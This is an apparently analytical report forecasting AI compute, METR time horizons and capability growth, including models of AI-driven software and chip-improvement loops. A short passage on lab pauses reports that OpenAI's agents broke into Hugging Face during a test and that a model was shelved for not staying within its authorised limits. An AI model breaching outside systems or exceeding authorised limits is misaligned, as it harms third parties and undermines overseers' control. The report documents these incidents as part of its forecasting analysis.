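While wafers and HBM are scarce, better software for chips that compete with Nvidia's increases the world's supply of compute mostly by getting more out of chips that would otherwise run poorly. It adds few chips, because AMD, Google and Amazon compete with Nvidia for the same inputs. If AMD's chips provided 5 percent of the world's useful compute and new software made them 40 percent more productive, the world's total would rise by 2 percent. The effect would be larger in China, where unreliable software holds back domestic chips, or if rivals used factories that Nvidia doesn't.

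### Counting each gain once

Forecasters can easily count a software gain twice, once as higher utilisation and again as algorithmic progress. If algorithmic progress is measured by the number of operations needed to reach a given test score, faster kernels don't affect it, and utilisation belongs in the forecast as a separate factor. If it is measured in chip-hours or dollars, it already includes the gains from faster kernels, so a separate utilisation factor would count them again.

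In a popular contest, programmers compete to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed accuracy on eight H100s, and they have cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. Some of the improvement came from better training methods and some from faster kernels and 8-bit arithmetic. A forecast that treats the whole fifteenfold gain as algorithmic progress and then adds another gain for utilisation would count the faster kernels and arithmetic twice.

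Suppose that in one year a lab's chips provide 2.5 times as much peak compute, utilisation rises from 35 to 45 percent, and the chip-hours needed for a given result on the same hardware fall by a factor of 3. The combined gain is 2.5 × 3 = 7.5. Multiplying by 1.29 for the rise in utilisation would give 9.6, but this counts the rise twice, because the fall in chip-hours already includes it. If the factor of 3 referred to operations instead, 9.6 would be right.

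Number formats can cause the same error. A lab that moves its training from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers may double its useful operations, but H100e is already based on the 8-bit peak, so the change should appear only as higher utilisation of that peak. The extra factor of 1.8 in Epoch's result applies to serving agents, so a forecaster can use it to estimate how many agents the chips will support, but not to raise an estimate of training compute.

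## Turning compute growth into a capability forecast

Forecasts of chips, power and utilisation produce an estimate of compute. To predict what AI models will be able to do with it, a forecaster needs a measure of capability that can keep rising for many years and a rule that links that measure to compute.

### Two measures of capability

Most AI tests are useful for only a year or two, because models soon get nearly everything right. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have lasted longer.

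METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR times skilled people on mostly software tasks and runs the model about eight times on each, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50 percent horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The 80 percent horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter.

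Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these values:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The interval around the last figure runs from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had few failures from which to estimate the model's limit. METR later put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks.

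METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving quickly on tasks where a program can check the answer but did worse on tasks that need judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

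The measure is easy to misread. In a post for METR, one of its main developers explains that a 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. The model usually finishes much faster. An employer also can't hand over every task shorter than 12 hours, because some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. Horizons also differ between fields, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a small, biased sample.

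The ECI combines many benchmarks into one score. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the scores of models tested on several benchmarks. Globaia explains that the scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that old scores can move by a few points when Epoch AI refits the index. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. These models write out long chains of thought before they answer. Models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, the best score would be in the high 160s in late 2026.

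The writer Ramez Naam says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. At that rate, fourteen points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months.

Naam mainly argues that neither measure describes real work. Using data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI, he finds 80 percent success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after he adjusts for ambiguous or impossible requests) and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from the ECI were 33 and 41 times longer. Some of the gap arises because METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. A constant gap would not distort a forecast of growth, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026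 than the METR trend implies. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores of any model, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### A rule linking horizons to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a simple rule from four quantities:

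- Y, the 50 percent time horizon
- C, the compute used to train the model
- E, the compute used for experiments
- A, a multiplier for better algorithms, so that doubling A is worth as much as doubling C

They start by assuming that the horizon depends only on the product of A and C, which they call effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve because labs run experiments. The model borrows an equation that economists use for research in general:

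dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms:

growth of A = k × E^λ ÷ A^β

If E^λ grows faster than A^β, algorithmic progress speeds up, which makes A^β grow faster too. The two soon grow at the same rate, and from then on

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

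"Growth" here means the logarithmic rate, so fourfold growth in a year counts as ln 4, or 1.39.

The last piece is γ, the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1 percent. Growth in the horizon is γ times the growth of C and A together. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, this becomes

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Horizons and OpenAI's compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, so within this model γ must have been constant too. With γ constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of horizons.

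Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and take a value of about 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. The horizon's exponential growth rate should therefore be 0.885 times that of compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon grows 3.4-fold and doubles every 6.8 months. METR measured a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025. The match is encouraging because γ comes from other companies' models.

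The most questionable assumption is that algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute. This rules out AI speeding up research by replacing human researchers. Whitfill and colleagues also try a version in which human staff matter and keep growing in number at OpenAI's usual pace. In that version, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

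If γ is constant, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for models built with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families are suitable for testing this because each comes in several sizes trained in nearly the same way. METR measured the Llama models' horizons directly, though less carefully than usual. The other horizons are inferred from scores on several benchmarks.

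After each family and benchmark gets its own starting level, a single slope fitted to all 30 data points explains 90.6 percent of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906). The trend flattens for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama sizes on the same text, so the ratio of data to model size varied and some sizes used their compute more efficiently than others. Replacing actual compute with the smallest amount that would have reached the same training loss raises the R² to 0.949 and removes some of the flattening.

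A slope of 0.454 means that ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. The fit holds over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it is based on two model families that are now old. It also tests only half of the theory. Models within a family share their algorithms, so comparing them can't show whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress.

### What slower compute growth would do

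The rule lets a forecaster adjust any past trend:

new doubling time = old doubling time × ln(old compute growth) ÷ ln(new compute growth)

If a lab's compute growth slows from fourfold a year to 2.5-fold, the rate at which the world's new capacity has been growing, a seven-month doubling time for capability becomes 7 × ln 4 ÷ ln 2.5, or 10.6 months. The calculation should use the lab's own growth rate, which can exceed the world's only while the lab's share of capacity is rising.

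Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's internal spending forecasts up to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their forecast, the slowdown delays a model with a 50 percent horizon of one month, or about 167 working hours, from 2029 to 2033. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because less of the progress towards them happens before the slowdown. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are much longer, and even a one-week horizon arrives seven years late, compared with two years in the main version.

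The forecast dates now look too late. METR's central estimate put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fewer than four doublings below one month in February 2026. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, it would reach one month by mid-2028.

### Why horizons sped up after 2023

The horizon rose 18-fold in the 14 months between o1 and Opus 4.6, doubling every 3.4 months. Given the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6, the doubling time could be anywhere from two to five months. METR's plot shows a doubling time of about four months for recent models, according to Newsroom America.

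Compute growth didn't speed up to match. Under the model, compute would have to grow more than tenfold a year for the horizon to double every four months, but OpenAI's grew about fourfold. Something else must have lengthened horizons, or the change is smaller than measured.

Measurement explains part of the speed-up. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models passed through the easier range between GPT-4 and o1, so some of the speed-up in 2024 was probably an artefact. The growth since o1 was outside that range, but METR's developer is concerned that few people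 have actually been timed on the longest tasks. If METR's estimates of those times are too high, the acceleration in 2025 is overstated.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the leading candidate among the real causes. In RL, a model attempts tasks, and training reinforces whatever led to success. Labs used little compute for RL before the first reasoning models, so they could increase that amount very fast without a larger total budget. Suppose, for illustration, that RL takes 1 percent of a training compute budget that grows fourfold a year. If the lab raises that share to 50 percent over 18 months, RL compute grows 400-fold while the budget grows eightfold. After that, RL compute can't grow much faster than the budget.

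If this explains the speed-up, the doubling time should return to about seven months once RL has caught up, but the gain already made would last. Two years of four-month doublings leave horizons about six times as long as the old trend would have, a lead of 18 months. The gap between 14 and 6 ECI points a year fits this explanation, because RL distinguishes reasoning models from other models. But the data don't yet show the catch-up ending, since the frontier was still rising at 14 points a year two years after reasoning models appeared.

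Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that this accounts for much of the recent gain. A lab pays for training once but for longer answers every time someone uses the model, so serving costs limit this source of progress. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord compared OpenAI's published charts for o1 and concluded that a tenfold increase in RL training helps about as much as a threefold increase in compute per answer. Labs could afford tenfold increases while RL was a tiny part of the training budget. Once RL is half the budget, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost more than fivefold. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

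Ord is probably right that RL is an expensive way to improve a model, but longer answers no longer look like the main source of gains. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) relays OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a test of long professional tasks at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI had cut its prices by 20 percent, which is far too little to explain the drop in cost. These are the company's own figures, but if better scores came mainly from spending more on each answer, one would expect the cost to have risen.

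Better training data could have much the same effect as better algorithms. Labs can buy or build large numbers of practice tasks with answers a program can check. Progress would then continue as long as labs can keep making harder tasks, and it would be faster in coding and mathematics than in work that needs judgement. METR found this pattern in November.

Anthropic's progress may have sped up again. METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR also considered hiring, new data and a single research breakthrough.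 Any of these could have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think they could explain why it lasted. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

Outsiders can't easily judge the evidence for that conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found persuasive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two of METR's caveats, that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. The case for lasting acceleration depends on unreleased models. Naam points out that Anthropic was also catching up with its rivals for part of this time. Epoch's index for the whole industry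 has followed a straight line since September 2024.

For a forecast, the cause of the speed-up matters as much as the slowdown in compute. These are the results over two years:

| Assumption | Doubling time | Growth in horizon over two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old trend, compute grows 4x a year | 7 months | 11-fold |
| Old trend, compute slows to 2.5x | 10.6 months | 5-fold |
| Recent trend, compute grows 4x a year | 4 months | 64-fold |
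| Recent trend, compute slows to 2.5x, all progress slows in proportion | 6.1 months | 16-fold |
| Recent trend, compute slows to 2.5x, the extra progress continues | 5.0 months | 29-fold |

In the last row, the 1.3 doublings a year that separate the four-month trend from the seven-month trend are treated as independent of compute, so only the other 1.7 shrink. If that extra progress instead stops when RL has caught up, the second row applies.

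### How far algorithmic progress depends on scale

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is almost a threefold fall each year. Whitfill and colleagues used METR's time horizons to estimate a 3.5-fold fall each year, with an interval of about 2 to 37. Unlike Ho's, their figure includes improvements made after a model's main training. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the method behind the ECI, estimates a fall of about sixfold each year.

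Forecasters often multiply compute growth by an estimate of algorithmic progress as if the two were independent. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, effective compute grows 14-fold. If compute growth slows to 2.5-fold and the forecaster holds algorithmic progress constant, effective compute grows 8.8-fold. In the Whitfill model, however, slower compute growth means fewer new experiments, which slows algorithmic progress to about 2.4-fold, so effective compute grows only about sixfold.

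Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found another way algorithms depend on compute. They removed important innovations one at a time from small models and measured the loss in efficiency. Those innovations explained less than a tenfold gain, and others in the literature explained less than a further tenfold. But Ho's method implies a 22,000-fold gain over the same 11 years.

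The switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers accounted for most of the missing gain. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so it is modest in small models and much larger in large ones. By extrapolating to large models, Gundlach's team could account for a 6,930-fold gain. For small models, the total gain was under 100-fold, which means algorithms improved no more than about 1.5-fold a year.

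If later innovations behave like the transformer, a lab whose training runs stop growing will also make slower algorithmic progress. That would support the link Whitfill and colleagues assume between compute and algorithmic progress, though through the size of the final run instead of the number of experiments. But the switch to the transformer dominates the result, and many of the other changes Gundlach's team tested helped about equally at every scale. The result doesn't show how much of today's progress, which relies heavily on RL, depends on scale.

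### From new chips to a released model

Whitfill's model assumes that compute changes the horizon immediately. In practice, chips start running about a quarter after they are sold. Training can then take several months, followed by testing and release.

Anthropic's recent models give a rough figure for the last stage, from the end of training to release. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training a model known as Model 3 in August or September 2026. Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, identifies Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, as a variant of that model. The delay was therefore between one and three months. Adding three months for installation and three to six for training gives seven to twelve months from the sale of a chip to its first effect on a public model. Chips sold in early 2027 would matter mostly for models released from late 2027.

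Part of the past growth in training compute came from longer runs. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have lengthened by 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that this has supplied about a third of the growth. A lab can't continue this indefinitely, because a run that starts early is stuck with older chips and methods. Suppose hardware and algorithms together improve at a logarithmic rate g. A run of length T that must finish on a fixed date starts T earlier, so its effective compute is proportional to

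T × e^(−gT)

which is largest when T = 1 ÷ g. Epoch assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.4. The longest worthwhile run is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On the present trend labs would reach it in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If algorithms improve sixfold a year instead, the limit is under six months.

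When training runs stop getting longer, the annual growth factor of training compute falls by a factor of 1.4 unless labs put more chips on each run. If training compute was previously growing fourfold a year and experimental compute is unaffected, the doubling time in the Whitfill model rises from 6.8 to 7.7 months.

A shortage of data could also limit progress. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and expects models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. That date matters less now that labs rely more on RL and model-generated text. Infobae reports that METR saw no sign at Anthropic that data, compute or algorithms would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months, but METR said it had little confidence in this.

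### When labs hold models back

In 2026 safety problems also slowed AI companies in turning compute into released models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company paused some RL training for two weeks in August, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In late September it paused training of its most capable models again, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company paused its riskier RL training for several weeks.

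OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so the public waited perhaps a month longer for a new flagship. With horizons doubling every four months, a one-month delay leaves the best public model's horizon about 16 percent shorter on any given date. That difference is small compared with the error in measuring horizons. Meanwhile, the chips could do other work, such as serving customers or running safer experiments.

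Longer or coordinated pauses would matter far more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on frontier labs to slow down together, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. If the labs slowed down together for a year, the stock of chips would keep growing while released models improved little, and the labs would have much more compute available when they returned to full speed.

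## Allowing for AI that speeds up its own software and hardware

Whitfill and colleagues' rule for time horizons doesn't account for the possibility that AI will do so much of a lab's research that progress speeds up without any extra chips. Many researchers think that could happen, so a forecaster needs a way to allow for it.

### Three loops and their delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three loops through which AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and data that produce the next AI. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, leading to better chips, which are used to train better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories.

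| Loop | Main delay | New investment needed | Chance that progress accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | None in hardware | about 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make enough new chips | New chips, sometimes new machines | about 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | Factories, machines, robots and power | about 80% |

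The percentages are rough judgements about each loop on its own, assuming that AI already does all the work in that loop and that no obstacle such as regulation slows it. Progress accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result, because each doubling then takes less time than the last. For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of research effort, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. For hardware, each past doubling of all research inputs produced roughly five doublings of compute per dollar. More thinking alone would achieve less, because those inputs included laboratories and equipment.

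They expect the software loop to start first, because labs can train AI on records of their own researchers' work and a program can often check the result. Chip engineers, by contrast, pass on much of their knowledge in person, and many of their experiments take place in a factory.

### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

The main dispute about the software loop is whether AI researchers, however many there are, would run out of compute for their experiments. Economists study such questions with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

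Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is research compute, L is research labour by people or AI, and a is the weight on compute. The parameter r measures how easily one input can replace the other. The two are interchangeable if r is 1, while if r is negative, a shortage of either one limits progress no matter how much there is of the other.

Set K and L to 1 today, so that Y is also 1. If r is negative and labour grows without limit, L^r shrinks to zero and Y can't rise above a^(1/r). With a = 0.5 and r = −0.5, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2), or 4. With r = −0.2, it is 0.5^(−5), or 32. The formula gives these speeds with compute fixed and a = 0.5:

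| r | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.2x | 32x | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 2.8x | 10x | 32x |
| −0.4 | 2.4x | 4.9x | 5.7x |
| −0.5 | 2.3x | 3.8x | 4x |

Epoch AI used an estimate for US manufacturing, equivalent to r = −0.4, to argue that a software loop would soon fizzle out.

Even a ceiling of 4 would make a big difference at first. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, and that each doubling of effort eventually doubles efficiency. If AI labour suddenly made research four times as productive but all research inputs then stopped growing, algorithms would improve 5.4-fold in the first year. But new ideas would get harder to find, and the total gain after three years would be 14-fold, compared with 27-fold if research inputs had kept tripling every year without the AI speed-up.

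If compute keeps growing, algorithms stay about four times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. At a rate of progress of threefold a year, that is a lead of about 15 months. With a ceiling of 32, the lead is just over three years.

### What the labs' spending suggests

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily compute and labor substitute for each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024, they compared each lab's research compute per employee with the price of compute relative to pay. If labs buy far more compute per employee when compute becomes relatively cheaper, the two are probably easy to substitute.

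Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − r). Above 1, there is no ceiling. Their basic version gives 2.58, or r = 0.61. Another version, which counts how many experiments near the size of a frontier training run a lab can run, gives −0.10. That is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

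The two versions give different results because frontier models grew so fast. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and labs bought so much more of it that its share of their costs rose, as happens when one input can replace the other. But the compute used in frontier training runs grew even faster than its price fell, so a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive relative to pay. If compute is measured in frontier-sized experiments, labs were spending a growing share of their costs on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

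The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance and makes the −0.10 estimate especially fragile. They took the ratio from a report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is nine times as much compute for experiments as for training, partly because it counts any training that didn't go into a released model as an experiment. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

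If compute and labour can't substitute for each other in AI research, algorithms can improve explosively on fixed compute only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI.

### Davidson's case against a low ceiling

Tom Davidson makes the case for the software loop in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He first notes that the economic estimates are hard to get right and mostly come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas AI could change it by a factor of thousands. That is a good reason to distrust r = −0.4, but the true value could be lower or higher.

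He also points out that estimates of r rise towards zero over longer periods, as companies find methods that suit the inputs they have. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise research in days or weeks instead of years. A sceptic can answer that finding out which new methods work also takes experiments, which need the scarce chips.

Economists' estimates account for extra workers, but AI systems doing research could also be smarter and faster than people. In a survey of eight human AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee. Nobody has tried this. The best researchers may also get more than their share of compute today, and a lab couldn't give everyone more than their share.

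Davidson also argues that research depends on the number of experiments, and that if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Sceptics reply that only experiments close in size to frontier training runs count. But training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute for a decade, so labs can run fewer such experiments than before, yet progress hasn't slowed. However, labs hired very quickly in those years, which could have hidden the effect of running fewer large experiments. Gundlach's team also found that the largest past gain, the switch to transformers, showed its full value only at large scale.

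He considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, because abundant labour would make it possible to end failing experiments early, learn more from small ones and tune every piece of code. He admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling, and no measurement rules one out.

Finally, he argues that a single route to better AI that avoids the compute limit would be enough. That route might be better training data or better tools around a model. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain how such a route could stall. If two necessary processes each use half of a lab's compute, cutting one's compute use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. AI might then cause a spurt of progress that ends when the other process accounts for most of the compute used.

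Davidson thinks r most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone will raise effective compute 100,000-fold in under a year. By his formula, the choice of r within his range already makes a threefold difference when labour has grown 1,000-fold, though he says the choice matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold.

His reasons make the manufacturing estimate a poor guide, but they don't show that r is close to zero. The labs' spending is consistent with either view.

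### Is the loop already sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know r by looking at the strength of the whole loop today. Progress sustains itself without more compute or staff if

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithms and research inputs have each grown about threefold a year. A unit of algorithmic progress here is a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, which adds about 6.5 ECI points. One extra point would therefore have to raise research productivity by 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent.

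For comparison, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9 percent a point. That gives the loop a strength of 0.56, so each round of improvement produces a smaller one. For the strength to reach 1, the staff would have had to become about 12 times as productive.

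The fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high, but the average since early 2025 may understate what a new model adds now. The result also depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. If they improve sixfold a year, as Epoch's ECI method suggests, instead of threefold, the threshold falls to about 9 percent, roughly the observed value. If they improve tenfold a year, another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the loop would already sustain itself.

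*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of improvement. AI has to become able to do more research tasks, or the tasks left to humans limit the pace of research. It also has to do more work per chip, or each task gets fewer chips as the list of tasks grows. The feedback loop sustains itself only if the returns to each kind of improvement are above 1.

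The estimated return is 3.45 for the range of tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency figure is yearly growth in efficiency divided by yearly growth in research staff (0.92 ÷ 0.86 in logarithms). Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 simulated combinations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that as a probability, since the simulated ranges only reflect published evidence. The more robust finding is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of combinations.

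The estimate for the range of tasks assumes that AI research divides into short and long tasks the same way 96 of METR's test tasks do. The model also leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so it doesn't address the dispute over r. It shows that AI labour might sustain the loop if experiments weren't scarce.

### What the labs report about themselves

The labs' figures are all self-reported:

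- OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.
- OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.
- Anthropic said that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
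- Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff. Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time, while models released in 2025 managed 50 percent.

These numbers mostly measure how much work labs give to AI. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays measures how much work it hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The 100-fold increase must have started from a share of 1 percent or less, and it also shows that agents use chips that could otherwise run experiments.

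Research speeds up less than coding does. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people reviewing code have become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If writing code once took half of a researcher's time and is now eight times as fast, the researcher gets 1.8 times as much done, because the other half of the work takes as long as before.

The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic thinks a stall caused by chips or energy is unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. The lack of flattening is weak evidence against a ceiling, because a lab would see clear gains before it saw the limit. Even with r = −0.5, the first tenfold increase in labour more than doubles the pace of progress.

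METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 is better evidence, because it measures results. It is consistent with a loop that is strong enough to speed up progress but not yet to sustain itself, and also with the early stage of a stronger loop.

### What AI does in chip design

The best-known case of AI in chip design is AlphaChip, which Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie described in *Nature* in 2021. It uses reinforcement learning to decide where large blocks of memory should go on a chip. The researchers reported that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers, who could take months. Google has since used it for several generations of its TPU.

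Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego rebuilt AlphaChip's method as closely as it could and found that older search methods and commercial software often did as well or better. Google replied that the group had skipped the stage in which AlphaChip learns from earlier chips, and had used much less compute. Much of Google's evidence comes from its own unpublished chip designs, so outsiders can't fully check either side. The layouts are good enough for Google to use in real products, but that doesn't show that AlphaChip made TPUs much faster, and placing blocks is only one step in designing a chip.

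AI now helps with other steps of chip design too. Synopsys and Cadence sell tools that use AI to search through design settings. Google's AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in 2025 that the company's models had made parts of its own chip smaller, though its engineers would have found the same changes with more time. Goldie and Mirhoseini have founded a start-up, Ricursive Intelligence, to automate much more of chip design. In these examples, AI mostly saves engineers time, which is well short of the loop Davidson and colleagues describe.

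Designing a chip faster shortens only the part of the schedule before manufacturing. Even if the first version works, fabrication, packaging, sale and installation still take eight or nine months. The new chip also needs the same scarce wafers, HBM and packaging as the one it replaces.

A better design can still increase supply without a new factory if it gets more compute from the same parts. If every chip sold in 2026 had been 20 percent faster but used the same amount of wafers and memory, sales that year would have been about 36 million H100e instead of 30 million. That would have raised the total sold by the end of 2026 by 12 percent, from about 50 million to 56 million. New manufacturing methods take longer to increase supply, because fabs may have to wait for ASML or another supplier to build new machines.

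### Which loops to include

A one-year forecast should extend the recent trend without adding a separate speed-up for AI's help with software research. AI was already helping while that trend developed, so adding more would count the help twice. The forecast should also leave out AI's effect on chip development, because the chips that will matter that year are already in production or close to it.

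A three-year forecast should use a range for the effect of the software loop. The low case uses the older seven-month trend in time horizons, adjusted for compute growth. The high cases add the extra progress that AI labour could produce before it reached a ceiling. With Whitfill's slope of 0.454, a fourfold gain in algorithmic efficiency makes horizons 1.9 times as long, and a 32-fold gain makes them 4.8 times as long. Labs might not get the whole gain within three years. A self-sustaining loop needs a separate scenario because a modest change to a trend can't represent it. Davidson's estimate of 10 to 40 percent has no date, so it shouldn't be used as the probability of a self-sustaining loop within three years.

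Towards the end of that period, AI-designed chips could also make price-performance grow faster than its usual 30 percent a year. The forecast can leave out robot-built factories, since even a conventional logic factory approved in December 2026 would sell no chips before mid-2029.

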